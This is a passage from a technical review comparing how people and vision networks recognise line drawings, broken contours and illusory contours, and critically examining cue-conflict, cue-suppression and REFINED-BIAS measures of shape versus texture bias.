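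None of these three studies of chat models tested the strongest systems of late 2026. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and the three commercial models in the October 2026 study were the smallest in their families. The failures to locate parts come only from older open models, because reading attention weights requires access to a model's internals. Utintu and colleagues found that newer open models came closer to the commercial ones in the part-order test, but the sketch made no difference in that test.

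## Local contour pieces, whole outlines and broken contours

A model that names a line drawing correctly may have used the whole outline or only a small piece of it. Local shape is the form of a short stretch of contour, such as the tight corner where the handle meets the wall in a drawing of a cup. Global shape is the arrangement of all the parts, with the cup's rim opposite its base and the handle on one side. Contour integration is the joining of separate, aligned fragments into one continuous contour. If someone erases every other stretch of the cup's outline, contour integration lets a viewer see the dashes down one side as a single wall.

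A model could name the unbroken cup from the corner alone. Suppose it has a filter that covers 33 by 33 pixels and responds strongly where a tight curve meets a straight line. The model keeps only the filter's highest response anywhere in the picture and answers "cup" if that response passes a threshold. It makes no mistakes as long as no other object it has to name has such a corner. But it would still answer "cup" if someone moved the handle to the underside of the base or erased everything except the corner. VGG-19 may have used rules like this when it recognised silhouettes whose parts Baker and colleagues had rearranged.

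Breaking the outline into dashes could cause this model to fail, because a gap might fall on the corner. But recognising a broken outline wouldn't prove that a model joins the dashes. Even a row of dots shows roughly where the walls, rim and handle are, and a model might recognise that arrangement without linking the dots.

### Closed and open contours

Funke and colleagues expected closed contours to be hard for CNNs to detect, because deciding whether a line closes on itself seems to require following it all the way round. Their main contours had three to nine straight segments, and the distractors had one or two. People saw two images in turn and correctly picked the one with the closed contour 88% of the time. The fine-tuned ResNet-50 made almost no mistakes, but it judged one image at a time, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

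The researchers then tested the network on 15 kinds of altered image without training it further.

| Accuracy | Changes to the images |
|---|---|
| Still high | Curved contours less than 100 pixels across, contours with more segments, no distractors, distractors with short segments, curved or dashed distractors |
| Somewhat lower | Very large contours, images reduced to two tones |
| At or near chance | A different line width, a different line colour, dashed curved contours |

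People were right 91% of the time when the lines were white instead of black, so a change of colour did not trouble them.

The dashed contours come closest to testing contour integration. But the network also failed on unbroken lines of a different width, so it may have failed on the dashes only because its training data had no strokes like them.

When the distractors also had short segments, BagNet-33 failed but ResNet-50 still did well. ResNet-50 apparently did not depend much on the loose ends that had let BagNet-33 do most of the task without the whole contour, so we can't infer ResNet-50's method from BagNet-33's. ResNet-50 may have traced the contour in a way that worked only for lines like those in its training images.

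### Objects made of dashes and dots

Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, tested people and more than 1,000 models on broken outlines of real objects. They started with background-free photographs of 48 objects, four in each of 12 categories: trucks, cups, bowls, binoculars, glasses, hats, pans, sewing machines, shovels, bananas, boots and lamps. A program extracted each object's contours and replaced them with either *segments*, which are short lines that point along the contour, or *phosphenes*, which are round dots that mark the contour's position but not its direction. The fullest pictures had as many fragments as would fit without overlapping, and eight sparser versions had as few as 12% of that number.

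Fifty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of visual noise, and then chose one of the 12 categories. Half saw segments and half saw dots. Everyone started with the sparsest pictures and worked up to unbroken contours and colour photographs, so they could have learned the objects along the way. But ten more people who skipped all the sparser versions did no worse on the fullest pictures, so learning probably made little difference.

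The researchers obtained the models' answers in two ways. For 621 models that already produced ImageNet labels, they converted the labels to the 12 categories, which made the test zero-shot. For all 1,038 models, they also fitted a linear probe to the activations of the layer before the output. They trained each probe on 120 other pictures with the same kind and density of fragments as the test pictures.

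In both people and models, accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of fragments. If x is the percentage of fragments present, the fitted curves are:

- People: accuracy = 0.29 ln(x) − 0.51
- Models with a probe: accuracy = 0.09 ln(x) + 0.03
- Zero-shot models: accuracy = 0.04 ln(x) − 0.03

The logarithm must be natural, because with base 10 the first formula would put people's accuracy on the fullest pictures at 7%, below the 8.3% expected from guessing. The model curves describe 528 networks that other researchers had already trained.

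| | 12% of fragments | 35% of fragments | All fragments | Gain from doubling the fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21% | 52% | 83% | 20 points |
| Models with a probe | 25% | 35% | 44% | 6 points |
| Zero-shot models | 7% | 11% | 15% | 3 points |

On the pictures with the fewest fragments, the models with probes did about as well as people, though the probes had been trained on similar pictures and the people hadn't. People pulled ahead as fragments were added, because each doubling of the number of fragments improved their scores about three times as much as it improved these models' scores. Most zero-shot models scored barely above chance even when every fragment was shown.

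These curves are averages, and some models did much better than others. Across models with probes, accuracy correlated strongly with the number of training images (r = 0.81) and more weakly with computation per image (r = 0.33). Only models trained on billions of images came close to human accuracy. The best model averaged 55% over all conditions, including photographs and unbroken contours, while people averaged 59%.

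This correlation doesn't show that more photographs would be enough. The largest training sets come from the web, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues found millions of drawings and other renditions in one web collection. Some of these may well have dotted or dashed outlines.

The May 2024 version of GPT-4o was by far the best zero-shot model, and Lonnqvist and colleagues describe its performance as close to human. It received the same instructions as the people and had no probe. The comparison favoured it somewhat, because people saw each image only briefly, followed by noise, and GPT-4o did not. The test doesn't show how it recognised the objects.

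### Whether the design of the network matters

Neuroscientists have traditionally attributed contour integration to sideways connections between cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images. Lonnqvist and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Linsley and colleagues in which ordinary CNNs had difficulty learning to link line segments across an image, while a network with similar sideways connections succeeded.

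The large comparison suggests that such connections aren't necessary. The type of network explained much less of the difference in accuracy than the amount of training data did. Among models trained only on the standard ImageNet photographs, CNNs averaged 32.5% and vision transformers 31.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Transformers can use information from distant patches in their early layers, but this gave them no advantage on broken outlines.

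Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, show that a CNN can integrate contours much as people do in a single pass from input to output, without sideways or backward connections. It could do this because the area of the image that each unit covers grew gradually from layer to layer, and because the network was biased towards straight or gently curved contours. A network's design can therefore help it join fragments, although Lonnqvist and colleagues found little difference between the broad families of networks they compared.

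### What an advantage for segments means

Lonnqvist and colleagues measured contour integration by subtracting each model's accuracy on dots from its accuracy on segments, a difference they call *integration bias*. A model that recognised 60% of the segment pictures and 50% of the dot pictures would have an integration bias of 10 points. They reasoned that people join fragments much more easily when the fragments line up, and that dots can't line up in this way because they have no direction.

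People did about two standard deviations better with segments. Models showed the same preference, at about 1.6 standard deviations with a probe and 0.8 without one. Models with a larger integration bias were also more accurate overall, and those trained on more images tended to have a larger bias (r = 0.59). The researchers conclude that models learn contour integration from large amounts of data, and that this integration underlies human-like recognition.

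Part of this pattern follows from how integration bias is measured. A model that guesses on both kinds of picture has a bias of about zero, so only models that do better than chance can have a large one. Integration bias may also partly reflect how good a model is in general, because it correlated with accuracy both on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage (r = 0.67 for both, in a subset of 50 models).

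A model could also do better with segments than with dots without joining the segments. Each segment shows the contour's direction at one point, which a dot doesn't, so a model could use the proportions of upright, level and slanted segments to tell a shovel from a bowl. A useful control would turn each segment by 90 degrees in place. The picture would still contain as many directions as before, but neighbouring segments would no longer line up. If accuracy fell to the level for dots, the case for integration would be much stronger.

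A conference abstract, *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, interprets a similar experiment with segments and dots in almost the opposite way. It concludes that object recognition is possible without contour integration, and that networks integrate contours as people do only at coarse scales. The networks' ability to integrate contours also seemed independent of how well they recognised objects overall. The disagreement is mainly about whether integration causes better recognition, which can't be determined from correlations between existing models.

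Lonnqvist and colleagues therefore trained several copies of ResNet-18, a small CNN, on ImageNet photographs together with broken-outline versions of the same photographs, made of segments, dots or both. These networks became better at recognising fragmented objects and acquired an integration bias, but became slightly worse at recognising colour photographs. On cue-conflict images, they also favoured shape more than a ResNet-50 that earlier researchers had trained on stylised photographs to make it favour shape.

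The lack of texture in the extra images can't fully explain this, because networks trained on unbroken contours, which also lack texture, showed little or no such effect. Something about the fragments mattered, but training on dots alone, which have no direction, also produced a strong preference for shape. The networks may have learned to use the positions of many separate marks, which would help with global shape whether or not they joined the marks into a line.

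### Why unbroken contours were easy for these models

Lonnqvist and colleagues report that most models, like people, scored close to 100% on unbroken contours. By contrast, VGG-19 recognised only two of the 40 outlines in an earlier study by Baker and colleagues.

The study gives no separate zero-shot score for unbroken contours, but its averages allow a rough check of whether models could name them. The study used 20 kinds of picture, of which 18 had fragments, one had unbroken contours and one was photographs. If each kind counted equally, a model that named every photograph and guessed on everything else would average 13%, and one that also named every unbroken contour would average 17.5%. In the seven families that included only models trained by others, the zero-shot averages ranged from 17% to 20%. This fits the claim that many models could name the contours, though a model that did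 slightly better than chance on fragments could average 17% while only guessing on unbroken contours.

Limiting VGG-19 to these 12 categories must have helped, since it ruled out answers such as "envelope" and "corkscrew", but it can't account for a nearly perfect score. In the earlier test, the right label for an outline ranked 328th on average, ahead of about two-thirds of the others. A label at exactly that position would rank above all 11 randomly chosen alternatives only about 1% of the time. The ranks varied, so VGG-19 would have done better than that on some outlines, but with an average rank this low, it would still have got many others wrong.

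The pictures also contained much more information than those of Baker and colleagues, who used thin black lines that showed only the outer edge of each object. The program that Lonnqvist and colleagues used also extracted inner contours, such as the rim of a cup, and drew strong edges more brightly than weak ones, so its output was closer to a faint photograph than to a pen drawing. In addition, 11 of the 12 categories were manufactured objects, which VGG-19 had recognized more accurately than animals in other tests.

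Newer training probably helped too, since many of the models had learned from web images. But it can't explain the whole difference, because the networks that Biscione and colleagues tested on unbroken line drawings were of similar age and still did far worse than people. Richer pictures and fewer answer choices most likely account for much of it. Testing VGG-19 on the newer contour images, with only 12 possible answers, would show how much of the difference could be due to the model's age.

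### Contours with no line or edge

People can also see a contour where none is drawn. In an abutting grating, two sets of parallel lines meet, with one set shifted so that its lines fall between those of the other. People see a sharp boundary along the line ends, although the background is equally bright on both sides.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception*, trained seven standard networks, both CNNs and transformers, on ordinary handwritten digits. They then tested the networks on digits hidden in gratings, where only the line ends revealed the shapes. The networks named at least 97% of ordinary digits correctly, but most of their scores on the gratings were close to the 10% expected from guessing. In earlier work by Fan and Zeng, people scored 95% to 99%, while the vast majority of 109 models did little better than guess.

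One result from Swin-B, a vision transformer, looks like an exception. It correctly identified 96% of the digits made from closely spaced lines on one diagonal, but only 12% when lines with the same spacing ran along the other diagonal. A network that detected the boundary in the first case should also have detected it in the second, so the high score probably came from some accidental feature of the pattern.

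Zhang and colleagues built a network, ICPNet, with connections from later layers back to earlier ones and filters that cover areas of several sizes. They also trained it to detect edges while it learned the digits. The ranges in the table cover gratings in four directions.

| Spacing of the lines, in pixels | People | ICPNet | ICPNet without edge training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98–99% | 67–81% | 19–31% |
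| 6 | Not tested | 98–99% | 99% |
| 8 | 95–99% | 35–58% | 32–42% |
| 10 | Not tested | 94–98% | 94–98% |
| 12 | Not tested | 28–38% | 10–25% |
| 14 | Not tested | 77–96% | 95–98% |

ICPNet did far better than the standard networks, but its accuracy rose and fell with the spacing, while people's didn't vary this way across the two spacings they saw. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a perceptual bias in the network and note that spacing also affects how people perceive such contours. But the weak results all came at spacings that were multiples of four pixels. ICPNet repeatedly halves the image's resolution, so a simpler explanation may be that some spacings line up with the pixels it keeps.

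The contribution of the backward connections is also hard to judge, because adding them to a basic version of the network raised accuracy in some conditions and lowered it in others. Adding the filters of several sizes had a much larger effect at the spacings where ICPNet did best. With six-pixel spacing, for example, it raised accuracy from 35–50% to about 98%.

All these networks were trained only on small pictures of digits or, in a second experiment, clothes. Their failures show that a network can learn to recognise a shape from ordinary edges without being able to recognise it from line ends. These networks evidently had not developed the later stage that Sayim and Cavanagh's explanation of line drawings requires. The results don't show how a model trained on billions of varied images would handle the same gratings.

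### Filling in a missing boundary

Masked autoencoders, a different kind of network, complete contours more readily. They are vision transformers that learn without labels by predicting the pixels of patches hidden from them. In *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined how these networks fill gaps. When they hid the middle of a straight line, the network usually predicted a line through the gap. When the two visible ends were out of line, its prediction was often blurred or displaced.

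Nearby pixels could explain that result, so the researchers next hid one segment of a longer broken contour. They kept the two neighbouring segments fixed and rotated five more distant ones. In the examples shown, the predicted segment often became weaker or more diffuse, so the network was using the wider contour as well as the neighbouring segments.

To test whether the network relied on local or global shape, they hid one arm of a cross. Continuing the nearby edges would close the gap with a straight boundary, while matching the opposite side would restore the arm. They also hid one lobe of a circle with rounded lobes. They made 72 versions of each shape and calculated the mean squared difference between the network's pixels and each possible completion. A smaller difference meant that the network's output was closer to that completion.

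| Shape | Training of the network | Difference from local continuation | Difference from symmetrical completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | Original | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Cross | Further training on photographs | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Cross | Further training on texforms | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Lobed circle | Original | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Lobed circle | Further training on photographs | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Lobed circle | Further training on texforms | 0.02 | 0.12 |

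Texforms are altered photographs that keep some texture and coarse form but no longer show recognisable objects. The original network usually restored the missing arm of the cross, which it could not have inferred from the edges beside the gap. After further training on 100,000 texforms, it almost always closed the gap with a straight boundary. Further training on the matching photographs didn't have this effect, so the arrangement of objects in the training images seems to have sustained the preference for global shape. But for the lobed circle, the preference was never strong, and it disappeared after further training on photographs.

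The researchers also used versions of the Kanizsa square, in which four discs with missing wedges make people see a square that isn't there. They hid the gaps between the discs and compared the edges each network predicted with the expected sides, some straight and some curved. They scored the match from 0 to 1, penalizing both missing and extra edges. The network with further training on photographs scored 0.52, and the one trained on texforms scored 0.26. Even the better network often produced edges in the wrong place. Each score comes from a single trained network, so repeating the training could change the size of the difference.

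Filling these gaps also differs somewhat from seeing an illusory contour. A person looking at a Kanizsa square can see that the paper between the discs is blank and still perceives an edge there. The masked autoencoder never receives the pixels in the gaps and is trained to fill them in, so its task is closer to working out how an outline continues behind an obstacle. A closer test of the human illusion would show the network the blank paper and check whether its activations for those patches resemble its activations for patches that contain a real edge.

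## Shape against texture: what cue-conflict and suppression tests measure

A network that fails on a drawing may need the missing texture, or the drawing may just differ too much from its training images. Geirhos and colleagues faced this problem when they tested people and four CNNs on silhouettes and edge maps of everyday objects. The CNNs did much worse than people on the silhouettes and worse still on the edge maps. To reduce the effect of unfamiliar images, the researchers made cue-conflict images intended to have as much colour and surface detail as a photograph. They then recorded whether people and networks named the class of the shape or the class of the texture.

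### How the cue-conflict test works

The researchers started with 160 colour photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle, clock and truck. They also collected 48 texture images, three per category. The animal textures were usually patches of skin or fur, while the textures for many man-made objects were pictures crowded with copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. They kept only source images that all four CNNs classified correctly.

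A program then combined pairs of images by style transfer, which uses a CNN to separate an image's layout from its texture. The program recorded the CNN's activations at each position in the object photograph. For the texture image, it recorded only how strongly pairs of filters responded together across the whole picture, which discards the layout. It then adjusted the pixels of a new picture until the CNN's activations came close to both records. The result might have a cat's outline and ears but elephant skin all over.

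The researchers made 1,280 of these pictures. According to TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library that distributes them, some have matching shape and texture, and the researchers left those out of most evaluations in the original study.

Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second, followed by visual noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture and said that there was no right answer. For the networks, the researchers converted ImageNet's 1,000 labels to the same 16 categories. They then calculated

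shape bias = S / (S + T),

where S is the number of answers that match the shape and T the number that match the texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

The formula leaves out every answer that matches neither class. Here are three networks with invented counts for 1,000 images:

| Network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias | Images whose shape it named |
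|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 300 | 500 | 40% | 20% |
| B | 400 | 600 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| C | 200 | 50 | 750 | 80% | 20% |

A and B have the same shape bias, although B named the shape twice as often. C named the shape no more often than A, but has twice the shape bias because it named the texture less often.

Answers often match neither the shape nor the texture. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a substantial share of the pictures were hard for both people and networks to recognise. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested CNNs trained on ImageNet with all 1,000 labels available. On average, the top-ranked label matched the shape for 4% of the pictures and the texture for 21%, so about three-quarters of the answers matched neither.

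Kim and colleagues also object to limiting the networks to a few categories. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", but "rabbit" isn't a permitted answer, the test records "cat", and the network may get credit for a shape it didn't recognise. This objection is weaker when the networks are compared with people, who also had only 16 choices.

The scores can vary between studies too. Kim and colleagues measured a shape bias of 26% for AlexNet, well below the 43% in the original study, though both studies found 22% for ResNet-50. The two studies may have tested differently trained copies of AlexNet.

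### Three faults in the pictures and the procedure

Burgert and colleagues argue that the design of the experiment pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape. They identify three faults.

The texture images also contain colour and pieces of shape, so a picture that combines a boat's shape with a chair's "texture" includes recognisable parts of chairs. A network that answers "chair" may be using contours. Geirhos and colleagues allowed for this by defining texture as any region whose statistics are the same throughout, even if it consists of many small bottles. Kim and colleagues found further signs of mixing when they compared networks' accuracy class by class. Accuracy on the supposed textures was partly related to accuracy on pictures that showed only shape.

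The texture also covers the background, so in a picture of an aeroplane with a clock texture, pieces of clock appear everywhere, while the aeroplane's outline appears once. CNNs combine evidence from all positions, so they receive far more evidence for "clock" than for "aeroplane". This imbalance can't explain the whole difference between people and networks, because people saw the same pictures and nearly always named the shape.

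The last fault is that the icons people clicked on showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged people to match shapes. Kim and colleagues found another possible reason for the high human score when they asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. They correctly named 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures. Someone who can't tell that a texture comes from a clock is unlikely to answer "clock", whichever cue they prefer.

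### Removing one cue at a time

To measure reliance instead of preference, Burgert and colleagues calculate

relative accuracy = accuracy with the cue suppressed / accuracy on the original images.

If a network classifies 95% of the original images correctly and 76% after the change, its relative accuracy is 0.80. A low value means the network relied heavily on what the change removed. This method counts every wrong answer, unlike the cue-conflict test.

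They tested 20 people and 12 networks on 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they divided each photograph into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces. To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a six-by-six grid. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, smoothing fur or grass but preserving most strong edges. They removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. People chose from written category names instead of icons and could click "not clear".

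| Relative accuracy | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| CLIP | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| DeiT | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| ViT | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a recent CNN | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
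| EfficientNet, an earlier CNN | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. The two shuffles indicate roughly how large the important features are. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, the coarse grid's pieces are about 75 pixels across and the fine grid's about 37. Standard ResNet-50 performed fairly well with the larger pieces and badly with the smaller ones, so it seems to need features that fit only in the larger pieces, perhaps an ear or a wheel.

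ResNet-50 improved from 0.28 to 0.62 because its training changed, while its design stayed the same. CLIP matched people most closely, and the researchers suggest this may be because it learned with text. But CLIP also learned from different images than the other networks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of text.

### Whether the suppression test supports its conclusion

The test weakened shape much more than it weakened texture. Burgert and colleagues checked the filter by measuring how much brightness varied within small windows and how much of the image was fine detail. After filtering, these measures averaged 0.52 of their original value. Their measure of shape, which compares the edges in the original and shuffled images, fell to 0.18 after the six-by-six shuffle. A network that depended equally on both cues could therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle than from the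 filter.

The filter may remove more texture than the figure of 0.52 suggests, because object outlines, which the filter is meant to preserve, also add to local variation and fine detail. The researchers found a similar pattern in related experiments on several photograph collections, where they used an ordinary blur. This blur left only about 0.35 of the texture measure, but it also reduced the shape measure to 0.66, so the test was less selective.

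The choice of photographs may also have made texture look less important. Most of the 800 were those a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and such images may contain enough evidence to be recognized without one of the cues. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50's average relative accuracy was 0.62 with texture smoothed and 0.24 with the pieces shuffled. Texture mattered more here than in the main experiment, but accuracy still depended more on local shape than on texture for 88% of the classes. Zebras, corn and stone walls were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

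Burgert and colleagues also tested the effect of the false borders that shuffling adds. They copied narrow strips along these borders from a shuffled image onto the intact original.

| Relative accuracy | False borders, 4 × 4 | Shuffled, 4 × 4 | False borders, 8 × 8 | Shuffled, 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
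| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.35 |

With the eight-by-eight grid, adding the borders alone reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by nearly half, and shuffling eliminated nearly all of it. The borders also interrupt some of the object's own contours, so the loss from adding them isn't purely an effect of the false edges. The borders may still account for much of ResNet-50's loss of accuracy on shuffled images, but little of ConvNeXtV2's. They matter more to the comparison between networks than to the comparison between shape and texture, because they reduce some networks' accuracy much more than others'.

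Some networks had also been trained on similar images. CutMix, a common training method, pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, which creates straight false borders and hides part of the object. According to the training settings that Burgert and colleagues compiled, eight of their 12 networks were trained with CutMix. Those eight scored between 0.44 and 0.76 on the six-by-six shuffle, and the other four scored between 0.22 and 0.42. CutMix may have taught networks to recognise an object from whichever parts remain visible. It can't simply have taught them to ignore false borders, because the modern ResNet-50 lost almost as much as the standard one when the eight-by-eight borders appeared on intact images.

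Burgert and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They say that shape, texture and colour overlap, and that their changes only reduce each cue, can add artefacts, and in some cases resemble methods used in training. They also note that brief glimpses and 16 categories may not capture the full range of human vision.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* supports a narrower conclusion than its title. The experiment shows that a standard ResNet-50 depended heavily on local shape in ordinary photographs, but it doesn't show that texture was unimportant. Part of the disagreement with Geirhos and colleagues is about definitions, since a small piece of a chair can count as texture in one study and local shape in the other. Both sets of results are compatible with a network that recognises objects mostly from small features and relies little on how those features are arranged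 overall.

### Separate scores for shape and texture

Kim and colleagues tried to fix the cue-conflict test by showing shape and texture in separate pictures. Their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 pictures from 20 classes. Ten classes have a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses and clocks, and ten have a distinctive surface, such as strawberries and brain coral.

A program made the shape pictures by cutting out the object, blurring its interior to weaken the texture, and drawing the remaining contours in white on black. It made the texture pictures by cutting patches from inside the object and rearranging them. People recognised 99% of the shape pictures and 87% of the texture pictures.

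A network can choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels. If the correct label is its first choice for a picture, the picture scores 1. If it is the second choice, the score is 1/2, and if it is the hundredth, 1/100. The network's shape sensitivity is the average over N shape pictures,

(1/N) Σ 1/rᵢ,

where rᵢ is the rank of the correct label for picture i. Ranks of 1, 2 and 100 would give an average of about 0.50. Texture sensitivity is the same average for the texture pictures.

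Kim and colleagues also calculate a shape preference, which is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. This ratio alone would hide the difference between a network that recognises both cues well and one that recognises neither, but they also report the sensitivities, which show it.

The new scores rank some networks very differently:

| Network | Shape bias on cue-conflict images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
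|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 6% | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, one modern training recipe | 20% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| InceptionV3, a CNN | 50% | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| CMT-B, a transformer with convolutional layers | 30% | 0.89 | 0.62 |

Adversarial training teaches a network to label images correctly despite tiny changes chosen to cause mistakes. The ResNet-50 in the table was trained on the strongest changes of one type. Its shape bias was more than three times that of the standard network, but, like network C in the invented example, it was worse at recognising both shapes and textures.

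By contrast, all eight modern training recipes that Kim and colleagues tested raised ResNet-50's shape sensitivity to between 0.75 and 0.85, yet its shape bias stayed between 19% and 22%. Texture sensitivity also rose, so the shape-bias ratio did not reflect the improvement in shape recognition.

The relationship between shape bias and accuracy on ordinary photographs also depends on the measure. In the cue-conflict test, ResNet-50s that differed only in training were more accurate when they had a stronger texture bias, but networks that differed in architecture instead were more accurate when they had a stronger shape bias. Under REFINED-BIAS, networks with a stronger shape preference were more accurate in both comparisons. These are correlations, and a training method could increase both shape preference and accuracy without one causing the other.

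REFINED-BIAS never sets shape against texture, so it can't show which cue a network would follow when the two conflict. A network could recognise both the shape pictures and the texture pictures perfectly and still label a cat with elephant skin "elephant". The two sets of pictures also come from different classes, so a difference in score may partly reflect how easy the classes are to recognise.

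Kim and colleagues chose classes for their distinctive shapes or surfaces. With less distinctive classes, the expected effects of shape-focused training were no longer significant. They also judge the benchmark partly by whether its results match their expectations about each training method, which is weak validation because those expectations could be wrong. But the low sensitivities measured after strong adversarial training don't depend on those expectations.

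### Vision-language models and generative classifiers

Vision-language models show less texture bias than early CNNs, but in the available results their shape bias is still well below that of people. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested chat models on cue-conflict images. Shape bias averaged 63.9% when the models described the picture and 61.6% when they answered a question about it. The image network of CLIP ViT-L/14, which many of these chat models use, had a shape bias of about 60% when tested as part of CLIP.

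Most of the chat models scored higher than CLIP, which suggests that the stages after the image network can affect which cue decides the answer. The models included Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 and versions of LLaVA, so the averages are weak evidence about the chat models of late 2026.

Earlier work found that generative classifiers behave more like people than ordinary classifiers do. A generative classifier learns which images are likely, as well as which label fits an image, and can use this knowledge to choose a label. But in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the similarity to a resizing step that removes fine detail. When they blurred the images given to CLIP, without retraining it, its choices between shape and texture and its pattern of mistakes became much more like people's.

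Blurring an image can raise a network's shape bias without any change to the network, because it weakens fine texture more than the edges of large objects. Suppose the brightness of a finely striped surface alternates between 100 and 140. If each pixel is replaced with the average of itself and its two neighbours, the values alternate between about 113 and 127, so the contrast falls from 40 to 13. At the edge of a large object, the same blur turns values of 80, 80, 80, 200, 200, 200 into 80, 80, 120, 160, 200, 200. The edge is less sharp, but the dark and light regions still differ by the full 120.

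Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, tested the effect of generative training more directly. Their networks all had the same design and learned from the same images. The training followed from the identity

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x),

where x is an image and y its label. The first term on the right rewards a network for choosing the correct label, and the second for giving real images a high probability. The researchers weighted the first by 1 − α and the second by α, after adjusting their scales. They then trained networks with different values of α, from 0 for ordinary classification to 1 for purely generative training.

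Shape bias rose with α, reaching about 70% in the best mixed networks. Chang Ortega and colleagues excluded the purely generative network from part of the analysis because it hadn't learned to assign labels, which made its shape-bias score unreliable. They suggest that a classifier can succeed by detecting local textures, while a network that models whole images has to represent how their parts fit together.

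They also altered cue-conflict images in small steps to increase the probability each network assigned to them. This raised shape bias further in the networks with α of at least 0.3 but had almost no effect on the ordinary classifier.

Differences in resizing can't explain this trend, because every network used the same preprocessing. But the measure is a ratio, so we can't tell from the rise alone how much came from naming more shapes and how much from naming fewer textures.

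### What shape bias predicts about line drawings

A network has to label a line drawing from its contours alone, since there is no conflicting texture, and a high shape bias doesn't guarantee that it can. On the REFINED-BIAS shape pictures, which are close to line drawings, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 did worse than the standard one despite having a much higher shape bias, and the networks with modern training did much better without any clear rise in shape bias.

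Shape bias is more informative when networks differ in how much of the image each unit covers. Versions of BagNet whose units cover at most 9, 17 and 33 pixels across had shape sensitivities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.24, compared with 0.56 for ResNet-50, on which BagNet is based. Their shape bias was also very low, at 5% to 7%. A network whose units cover only a small area is limited on both tests because it can't relate distant parts of a contour.

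The shape pictures also show that a strong texture bias doesn't rule out recognising contours. In the study by Kim and colleagues, VGG-19 usually followed texture when it conflicted with shape, with a shape bias of only 15%, but its shape sensitivity was 0.61. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, the same design's first choice was wrong for all 40 outlines. The newer pictures had inner contours and came from classes with distinctive shapes. They were also white on black, so the network was less likely to mistake the page for an envelope. VGG-19 could evidently use contours when the pictures had enough of them.

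How a network gets a high shape bias also matters. After training only on stylised images, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%, but it became more vulnerable to blur than the standard network. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that it had learned to rely on sharp edges. Blurring the input raises CLIP's shape bias by removing fine detail, which could make drawings with thin lines harder to recognise. For example, if a row of pixels across a pen line has the values 255, 255, 0, 255, 255, averaging each pixel with its two neighbours gives 255, 170, 170, 170, 255, and the line loses two-thirds of its contrast.

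A shape answer also doesn't show how much of the shape the network used. When Kim and colleagues compared accuracy across classes, accuracy on the shapes in cue-conflict images was related mainly to accuracy on edge pictures, and not to accuracy on silhouettes. This suggests that the shape answers often came from local contours.

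## Depth and three-dimensional shape from lines

A network can classify a drawing of a cup without representing the cup as a solid object. To infer depth, it must also determine which side of each contour is nearer and how the surface curves.

### What lines can show about depth

A line drawing combines a square 10 cm wide with a circle of radius 4 cm, centred on the middle of the square's right side. If the artist leaves out the part of that side inside the circle, people normally see a disc in front of a square. If the artist instead draws the whole side but leaves out the half of the circle inside the square, keeping all the other lines the same, they see a square in front of a disc.

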